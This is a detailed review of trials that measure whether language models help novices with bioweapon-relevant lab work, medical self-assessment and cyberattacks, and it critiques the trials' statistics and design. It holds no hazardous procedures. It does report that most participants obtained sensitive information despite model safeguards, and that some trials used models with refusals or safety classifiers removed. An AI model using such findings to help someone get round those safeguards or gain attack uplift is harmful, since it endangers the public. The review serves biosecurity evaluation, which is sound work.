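*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which 12 teams of three played attackers and each wrote a plan. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

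Four experts in biology and four in security then rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), because a plan that fails in either respect is unworkable. A plan rated 9 and 1 therefore scored 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5. Scores did not differ significantly between the teams with AI and the others.

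With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The participants also weren't novices, because the organisers tried to give each team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

RAND also added three teams with different backgrounds. One knew language models well but had no experience in biology or operations. Walsh (2024), in a critique for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that this team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. One team is weak evidence, but Mouton and colleagues reasonably concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had AI. Such large differences between teams can easily hide an effect of the AI.

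OpenAI instead tested individuals, recruiting 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The five written tasks typically took each person about three hours in total. An outside expert scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used AI, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered questions the public version might refuse, so the larger difference among them doesn't show that AI helps experts more than students.

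According to Walsh, critics objected that OpenAI's results would have been significant without a statistical correction. Researchers often apply such a correction, which sets a stricter standard, because testing many outcomes raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck. The size of the trial matters more than the correction. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged, so its result was equally weak evidence for and against uplift.

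Walsh's more basic objection applies to both reports. They tested planning and access to information, so neither could show whether AI helps anyone create a threat. OpenAI also said its trial did not test physical work.

### The UK institute's results

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a much larger effect on written work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

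Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* treats AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 as a risk ratio when it says success was "almost five times more likely". AISI's summary gives no success rates, so a reader can't calculate the risk ratio. The table shows what the odds ratio would mean for three possible success rates in the control arm.

| Control arm | AI arm | Risk ratio |
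|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI scores AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It also checked selected protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scoring was sound. Those checks show whether a protocol can work, but not whether the novice who wrote it could carry it out.

AISI briefly reports that, in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for a control arm, so this result doesn't measure uplift. The link between heavier use and success is only a correlation.

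### Eight sets of biology tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a much broader trial with 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and political science, and worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one of the longer problems.

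| Task set | Kind of task | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting, selecting every correct statement | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical questions in the same format | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Questions on techniques in the same format | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, choosing one answer | 28 | 1.5 hours |
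| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One long problem in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants recorded their best answer and their confidence in it every half hour. They had up to 13 hours but could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last check. Participants with AI improved on most task sets as they went on, while the control arm hardly improved at all. A trial that stopped everyone after half an hour would have found less uplift.

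The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. People without that experience might have gained less.

The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control arm, needs correcting. In their results section, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjusting for variability, which gives a risk ratio of about 17 / 5 = 3.4. In the same section, they label the interval from 2.63 to 6.87 as a confidence interval for an odds ratio.

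The odds of a correct answer were about 5/95 without AI and 17/83 with it, which gives an odds ratio of 3.9. Rounding can explain the difference between 3.9 and 4.16, since accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% would give 4.15. So the 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, which the abstract describes as a ratio of accuracies. The corrected result is still large, with AI making novices about three and a half times as accurate, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points.

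The ratio is high partly because the control arm got so little right. On three of the task sets, participants had to select every correct statement and no others. If a question has five statements, random guessing gets it completely right about 3% of the time. On the virology test, participants in the control arm, using the web, scored 5.1%, little better than guessing, while those with AI scored 27.7%.

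The gains varied widely between tasks. Scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% on the human pathogen test and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one programming task, but neither arm scored any points on another programming task. By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports no significant difference in the main outcome of the eight-week laboratory trial.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI did better on three of the four task sets with expert scores, including the virology test (27.7% against 22.2%). They did worse on molecular biology (25.3% against 32.5%). But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. So the comparison shows that novices with AI can outscore experts who have less time, but it doesn't show that they have reached expert level.

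Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They looked for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, so the figure includes people who didn't mention any. About a quarter of participants with AI mentioned a refusal at least once.

### Novices with AI against the AI alone

Zhang and colleagues gave the same questions directly to the models. On many task sets, the AI did better without a novice.

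| Task set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best model) |

On molecular biology, novices using the AI scored about half as high as the AI did alone. For much of the test, the AI could have given them the right answer, but they submitted a wrong one.

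Zhang and colleagues take the result on Humanity's Last Exam as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. That may be true, but the result is poor evidence for it because the set had only 18 questions, and five correct answers would give 27.8%. The researchers also stopped collecting data for that set early because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online.

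### Chatbots and medical self-assessment

A trial in medicine found an even larger gap, and its transcripts help show where people fail to benefit from the AI's knowledge. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

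The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control arm had 1.76 times the AI users' odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control arm. Access to AI therefore gave negative uplift on naming conditions and no uplift on deciding what to do next.

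Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the loss occurred:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario by itself | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while talking with a participant | About 69% |
| The participant includes one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in conversation, and at least another 34 occurred after it had mentioned one.

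### Why users lose what the AI knows

Users often leave out information the model needs. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients, who may not know which symptoms matter, but a chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions will miss whatever the user left out.

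This was probably less of a problem for the biology novices, who had the full text of each question. It is likely to be worse in a laboratory or a bicycle workshop, where nobody has written the problem down.

Users also fail to pick out the right part of the reply. The medical chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose hardly better than chance. Their lists were less likely than the chatbots' suggestions to include a correct condition, partly because they were shorter, but the gap would have been far smaller if participants could recognise the best suggestion.

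Long replies may make this harder. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, answers written with AI were longer and slightly less clear than those written without it, and participants expressed more frustration. Much of the text seems to have come straight from the models.

Novices can't easily tell when the AI is wrong, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a model, which correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from their own conversation that the advice depended on small differences in wording. Two other participants seem to have trusted a model because it sounded confident or human.

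Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of the biology novices with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even so, when participants with AI were completely certain of their final answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Participants in the control arm were even more overconfident, being right only about 35% of the time when completely certain.

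More checking doesn't necessarily help when the person checking is less likely to be right than the model. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. This makes sense on a test where the AI alone does twice as well as the novice with AI. Deferring would be a bad approach to tasks where the model is often wrong, but a novice usually can't tell which kind of task they are facing.

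### Why one trial found uplift and the other didn't

In the two trials, AI made biology novices far more accurate but made the public slightly worse at naming medical conditions. This may be because the control groups faced very different tasks. Few people can answer a specialist virology question by searching the web, whereas Bean and colleagues used common conditions that many adults already know something about. They acknowledge that the results might differ for rarer conditions.

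The biology participants also had hours to work and could compare several newer models, while the medical participants each used one older model. Better models may have narrowed the gap since then, especially if they ask more questions before answering. They could also have widened it, because a model can get better at working alone without its users getting better at describing a problem. Bean and colleagues leave that question open.

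More thorough testing of the model alone can't show how much it helps novices. Bean and colleagues also scored the three models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Having another AI play the patient was cheaper than recruiting people, but it didn't predict their results either. In 300 simulated conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from real people.

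### A trial in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, researchers can test whether people complete a task, rather than how well they describe it, without needing a laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, and half of the participants had access to leading AI models.

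AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole exercise. On the easiest of the three, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder exercises with or without AI, so they could show little about uplift.

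## An eight-week laboratory trial, scored by task and by step

In the eight-week laboratory trial, as in the harder cybersecurity exercises, very few people finished with or without AI. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the main sequence of tasks. But the researchers also scored each task separately and broke most of the tasks into steps, and the AI arm looked better as the scoring became more detailed.

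Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, describes it in a summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. According to METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author, four people worked on the trial for more than a year and it cost $1.9 million. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* discloses that the Forum had no authority over the design but had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

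### Participants and tasks

The trial accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in its main laboratory techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, recruited in and around Boston, and half had a background in a biological science. Participants averaged about 115 on a non-verbal reasoning test with a population average of 100, so a random sample of the public might have found the work harder.

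The two arms were similar at the start. Fifteen people in the AI arm had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven in the control arm, but the overall difference in education was no larger than random assignment often produces.

The 39 sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and gave each participant 156 hours to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks model viral reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole workflow.

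The core sequence had three tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), assembly and production. The trial also included a warm-up in basic laboratory handling and a measurement task that opened later in the study.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had safety training, but nobody showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked and work on several at once.

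The AI arm used models without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous requests. Those filters therefore can't explain the results.

### Finishing the core sequence

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

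So few participants succeeded that it means very little which arm did better. If one more person in the AI arm had finished, the arms would have tied, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The interval for the risk ratio is also too wide to be much use, since it is consistent with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

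The difference in percentage points is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which allows for a modest benefit but excludes the gain that forecasters had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median predictions of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence against a large absolute gain from the models of mid-2025, but very weak evidence about whether there was a small one.

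### Results for each task

| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 (−2 to 28) |
| Assembly | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Production | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero. Cell culture came closest to a clear result, with a P value of 0.059. The AI arm would get a lead this large about 6% of the time if AI access made no difference.

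The P value of 0.059 is weaker evidence that AI helped than its closeness to the conventional 0.05 threshold suggests. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only results in the AI's favour, and a two-sided test would give a figure roughly twice as large. They also didn't correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task a separate skill. They chose both rules before they knew who was in which arm.

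The cell culture result was statistically significant among people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. There were 64 such people in each arm, and 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (one-sided P = 0.025). A two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

Restricting the comparison in this way loses some of the protection of random assignment, because having AI may affect who keeps coming. Of the 25 people left out, only two in each arm had passed the task, so removing them raised both success rates and widened the gap from 14 points to 17.

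The evidence on speed is somewhat better. Half the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half the control arm had by day 45. Counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole study, the AI arm was six days faster on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Successful participants needed a median of three attempts in the AI arm and four in the control arm. The AI arm also seems to have finished the warm-up sooner, in a median of two days compared with three, although the difference was significant in only one of the two statistical tests.

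More than half the control arm learned to do cell culture from the web, without AI. The researchers had expected it to be difficult for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to avoid contamination and judge by eye whether cells are healthy.

The production result is harder to interpret because participants could attempt production only after passing cell culture, and more people passed cell culture in the AI arm. Fourteen people passed production in the AI arm and nine in the control arm, which is 26% and 21% of those who had passed cell culture. Much of the AI arm's lead in production may therefore come from its lead in cell culture.

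After the study ended, the researchers also lowered the pass mark for production to a fifth of the original. They had given participants too little material for the original mark to be realistic, so they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before they knew which arm anyone was in, so they can't have meant it to favour one arm. The change was reasonable, but the 12% and 18% don't measure success by the original standard.

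### Combining the five tasks

Because most tasks had so few successes, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model allows for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. It also assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related, so an estimate based on very few successes moves towards the average of the others (partial pooling).

It is important to allow for personal skill here because the same people tended to pass several tasks. If success on each core task were independent of success on the others, about 2% of the AI arm and 1% of the control arm would have completed the whole core sequence, based on the success rates in the table. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The prerequisite explains some of this overlap, but not all.

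The model estimates that novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI as without it (a risk ratio of 1.42), with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. On a task that 12% of novices can do without AI, that ratio would mean about 17% could do it with AI.

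For the core sequence, the same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although fewer people in the AI arm finished it. The ratio is above 1 because the model also uses the other results, especially those for cell culture. Active Site's summary gives this interval as "between 0.69x and 2.4x" just after the raw completion rates of 5% and 7%, so a reader could easily assume that it was calculated from those rates alone.

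The researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome. Researchers who choose a model after seeing results can unintentionally pick one that gives a more interesting answer. The team reduced this risk by fitting four models, choosing among them by how well each predicted held-out data, and reporting that all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But with only five tasks, all chosen by the same team, the estimate for a "typical" task depends on how typical those five are, whichever model is used.

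### Scoring the steps

Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same score to someone who never started a task and someone who failed at the end. To capture partial success, the researchers publicly registered a milestone for each task before the trial. A larger share of the AI arm reached the milestone in cell culture (75% against 64%), assembly (29% against 24%) and measurement (18% against 9%). In production, ten people in each arm reached it. None of the differences was statistically significant.

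Most milestones came late in a task, so counting them still missed a lot of early progress. The researchers therefore divided every task except the warm-up into steps, with 22 steps in all. The early steps were starting the task, asking for materials and asking for the right ones, and the last step was passing the task. The researchers who ran the trial with BCG consultants had switched to counting steps for a similar reason, after almost nobody got the coding task completely right.

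The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its summary, almost certainly because it counts only the 17 steps in the core tasks and omits the five in the measurement task. In both counts, the exception is the last step of the assembly task, where the control arm was slightly ahead.

The AI arm's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps are cumulative. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts towards the four before it. If more people in one arm start a task, that arm will probably stay ahead for several steps even if AI doesn't help them after the start.

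The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. In the production task, one step used a lower threshold than the registered milestone. The AI arm was ahead at that threshold but behind by a fraction of a percentage point at the milestone, which ten of its 77 participants reached, compared with ten of 76 in the other arm. If the milestone had been one of the steps, there would have been a second exception.

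### From the furthest step to an odds ratio

To compare progress within each task, the researchers recorded the furthest step each person reached and fitted an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps but doesn't assume that each step represents the same amount of progress.

The model considers each step in turn and asks what the odds are of getting at least that far:

log odds of reaching step k or beyond = aₖ + b × AI

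Here AI is 1 for someone in the AI arm and 0 for someone in the control arm. Each step k has its own aₖ, which reflects how hard that step is to reach. The effect of AI, b, is the same for every step. The odds ratio is e (about 2.718) raised to the power b. An odds ratio of 2 means that access to AI doubles the odds of reaching any given step.

Suppose the odds ratio in the bicycle study is 2, with 100 people in each arm:

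| Got at least this far | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Started the repair | 80% | 89% |
| Removed the broken cable | 50% | 67% |
| Got the gears working | 10% | 18% |

Counting only finished repairs gives 18 successes against 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in the middle row, 67 against 50, would be statistically significant. The effect of AI is the same in both rows, but it is easier to detect where about half the people succeed. The ordinal model uses all the rows together, so it can detect an effect that pass-or-fail scoring misses.

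In the laboratory trial, the modelled probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The evidence is fairly strong at the top of that range but not at the bottom. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports these findings as exploratory, meaning that they suggest ideas for later trials to test.

The assumption that AI has the same effect at every step is also doubtful. In the assembly task, the AI arm was ahead at the first six steps but behind at the seventh and last, which 12 people finished, against 14 in the control arm. A single odds ratio averages the effect across steps, so it implies that AI also made people more likely to finish. The difference at the last step is small enough to be chance, but there is no evidence that the early lead resulted in more people finishing.

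Completing some steps is also weaker evidence of ability than it seems. Participants self-reported when they had started a task, and a person who requests materials may not know how to use them. In the assembly task, the AI arm made its first request for materials sooner than the control arm but took about as long to request the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that many of the 56 people in the AI arm who got credit for requesting the right materials then used the wrong ones.

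The researchers argue that partial progress matters because people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible for cell culture, where the AI arm was faster and had more successes by the end. For the assembly task it is speculation, because more time might have turned the AI arm's early lead into finished work, or everyone might have got stuck at the same place.

### How participants used the AI

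People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with language models than on any single website. But individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

Participants who used the AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed. For each standard deviation of extra use per session, the odds of success in cell culture were 1.39 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval (0.71 to 2.73) is too wide to establish a link or rule one out. Even a reliable link would be hard to interpret, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. In the UK institute's internal studies, by contrast, people who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

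A photograph might help a model diagnose a problem that a novice can't describe, yet 40% of participants in the AI arm had no recorded image uploads. The share who never uploaded one may be lower, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. Participants with more recorded uploads were no more likely to succeed in cell culture.

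Reasoning ability was a better predictor. Each additional standard deviation on the non-verbal test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success in cell culture, similar to the difference between the two arms (an odds ratio of 1.8). Earlier biology experience made no detectable difference, perhaps because nobody in the trial had much of it.

Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The researchers suggest that people learn some laboratory skills more easily from a demonstration than from text. YouTube's usefulness also helps explain why the uplift was small, since the control arm had access to it too.

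Participants in the AI arm grew less convinced over time that the models helped, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models were failing to meet practical needs. They may be right, since participants had little trouble getting instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers on the assembly task. But participants in each arm couldn't see how they would have done in the other. The AI arm's confidence in the models fell even though it was ahead on four of the five tasks, so participants' opinions are a poor guide to uplift.

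### The limits of the design

A participant who passed all three core tasks had still not completed the workflow they model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, especially in the assembly task, and never asked anyone to join the tasks together. The trial can't show whether AI would have been more useful for the missing parts, such as planning and buying equipment, or less useful, as it might be if those parts depend on money and contacts.

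Participants also chose what to work on, and the tasks opened at different times. The comparison between the arms is still fair because it counts everyone, but it can't show why the arms differed on any one task. For example, more people in the AI arm qualified for the production task, and working on it left them less time for assembly. That could have lowered the AI arm's success rate in assembly even if the models' advice was useful.

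The trial also had too few successes to detect a moderate effect, and the participants may not have got the best out of the models. As METR points out in its account of the trial, the result depends on how well people can use a model as well as on what the model can do, so more practised users might have gained more. Participants who reported more experience with language models at the start did not gain more from AI in cell culture, but those reports were rough and the comparison was small, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from practice.

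For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had ordinary chatbots, without specialised biology software or tools built on the models to make them easier to use.

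## Finding the step where novices fail

In the eight-week laboratory trial, a participant who got stuck partway through a task counted as failing every later step, so the step counts show where people stopped but not whether they could have managed the rest. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a segmented procedure, in which someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.

Suppose the bicycle repair has three stages, which are removing the broken cable, fitting a new one and adjusting the gears. In an ordinary test, 50 of 100 people remove the cable, 20 of those 50 fit a new one, and 15 of those 20 adjust the gears. The 75% success rate for adjusting the gears can make that stage look easier than it is, because the 20 people who reached it had already completed two difficult stages and were probably the best mechanics in the group. In a segmented test, staff would give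 each of the 100 people a bicycle with a new cable already fitted, and perhaps only 40 of them could adjust the gears.

Differences in who reaches a stage can also distort a comparison between two arms. If a chatbot helps weaker participants complete the first two stages, more of them reach the third stage in the AI arm than in the control arm. This may lower the AI arm's success rate at that stage even if the chatbot is useful there too. When everyone attempts every stage, the comparison is still between the randomly assigned groups.

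The eight-week trial was only partly segmented. People who failed the assembly task could still attempt production, because the researchers supplied the materials for it, but people who failed cell culture could not. Within each task, people had to start each step with their own results from the previous one.

Testing each stage separately may make the stages look easier than they would in sequence, because people who start each one with materials prepared by an expert don't have to work with the results of their own earlier mistakes. Researchers also can't multiply the success rates to find out how many people would finish the whole procedure, since the same people may pass several stages, as they did with the tasks in the eight-week trial.

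### Three days at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues made their recommendation after running the small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The pilot wasn't segmented. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet and ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model. Participants worked separately on a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to produce a protein. They had to pass each day's work before starting the next, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

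| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Produced the protein, according to a laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper reports that one person in the control group finished on the first attempt and one more on the second, but then gives the total as three of five. The individual results explain the mismatch: two people in the control group finished all three days on their second attempt, but the laboratory test found the protein in only one of their samples. One person in the ChatGPT group also finished without producing detectable protein. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as detecting the protein, so two of five people succeeded in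 the control group and three of five in the ChatGPT group.

A difference of one person is no evidence of an effect. Even the larger gap on the first attempt, when three people finished with ChatGPT and one finished without it, could easily be luck. If the same four people would have finished with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

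The daily results are more useful for locating the difficulty. Counting both attempts, participants tried day two 15 times and passed seven times, and each pass was followed by a pass on day three. Day two was the main obstacle. Day three may have been easy, or it may have seemed easy because only people who had passed day two tried it. Two of the seven people who passed every day did not succeed in the final test, so participants could make a serious mistake and still pass each day, since passing depended mainly on whether the bacteria grew overnight.

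### Help from staff

When participants said they were stuck, an expert offered help, such as with writing another prompt. Experts also briefly guided people who had failed and were about to try again. They wanted to get everyone through as much of the procedure as possible, which makes sense in a pilot meant to find where the problems are, but the help also spoils the comparison.

Because expert help was available, the control group had more than the internet. If people without ChatGPT got stuck more often, they would have received more help, which would make ChatGPT look less useful than it was. The second attempts fit this explanation. Four people in the control group had failed the first time and could get guidance, compared with two in the ChatGPT group. The gap in how many people finished then shrank from two people to one, though practice could also have narrowed it.

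Help with prompts could have had the opposite effect. A novice working alone has no expert to suggest a better question, so part of the ChatGPT group's success may be due to the staff. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't report how often each group received help, so even the direction of the error is unknown.

Splitting the procedure into segments would have made much of this help unnecessary. Staff could have let people fail on day two, recorded the failure, and given them correctly prepared material for day three.

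### What makes a good test procedure

From the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues drew five criteria for choosing a procedure, in order of importance:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe | No hazardous materials, and no likely mistake that could create any |
| Resolving | Very few people, or none, can finish without AI |
| Representative | The work and equipment match what the people of concern would realistically use |
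| Segmented | People can attempt each part even if they failed the one before |
| Objective | Results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement |

A measured quantity is more objective than an observer's note that someone produced "a high yield". For the same reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues want observers to record what participants do with the AI, such as which prompts they use, and to avoid guessing what participants think or feel.

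To measure uplift, a procedure must leave room for improvement, and some people must be able to complete it with AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues' criterion on resolution is that a study can't detect uplift if most of the control group can finish. This is true when nearly everyone finishes, but it is too strict as a general rule. In the eight-week trial, more than half the control arm passed cell culture, and that task still gave the clearest signs that AI helped. The core sequence was so hard that almost nobody finished it, even with AI.

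They also judge that their procedure had low resolving power, because people without AI mostly managed it. This judgement fits the results after two attempts much better than those after the first, when only one of the five people in the control group had finished. They accept that help from staff makes the judgement unreliable.

Finding a procedure that is both resolving and representative would take many trial runs, so Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest starting with a representative one and making it harder, for instance by shortening the time limit, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. This would probably work, but the choice of obstacle could determine the result. Novices have to diagnose a mislabelled sample, which a chatbot may be good at helping with, while a shorter time limit penalises anyone who has to read long replies.

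Participants complained that o1's replies were too long and detailed, which slowed them down. An earlier set-up used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it gave repeated instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that changing to o1 seemed to solve this "red-button problem".

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats such failures as more important than the pilot's completion rates. This is surely right, since each group had only five people. Watching a few people look for a button that doesn't exist is enough to show that the model gives bad advice about equipment, but not how often it does so or how much harm this causes.

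### Wrong choices in the assembly task

Staff can watch ten people for three days, but following 77 people's conversations with AI for eight weeks is much harder. METR lists searching hundreds of pages for wrong advice among the problems future trials will have to solve. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published an attempt at such a search for one part of the eight-week trial.

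The researchers looked at the assembly task, where participants had to make a selection on a computer before starting the hands-on work. They chose this step because everything afterwards depended on it, a model with enough information should have been able to get it right, and participants' notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

The original data seemed to show that novices knew which materials to use but lacked the manual skill to use them. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the trial's researchers coded 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people finished the task.

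However, many of those 56 people had requested several options, only some of which were right, so they got credit for a choice they may not have made. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI arm | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right selection | 56 | 33 |
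| Also chose a method that could work | – | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The recount changes the explanation for most of the failures. In the original coding, 44 of the 65 people who didn't finish had made the right selection and then apparently failed at the bench. In the recount, only 17 had made workable choices and then failed. Another 31 had used a selection or method that could not have succeeded, however skilled they were at the bench. The remaining 17 never requested materials.

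At least some of the wrong choices probably came from the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had already reported that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task.

### Wrong advice or missing skill

The recount is good evidence that manual skill was not the only obstacle, but it can't show how much each obstacle mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who made the wrong choices might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway, which is why they say the success rate there could be "as high as 41%". The 29 people who made workable choices may also have been more careful or better at reasoning than the rest, and so more likely to succeed there. The same problem applies to the 20 people who got as far as adjusting the gears.

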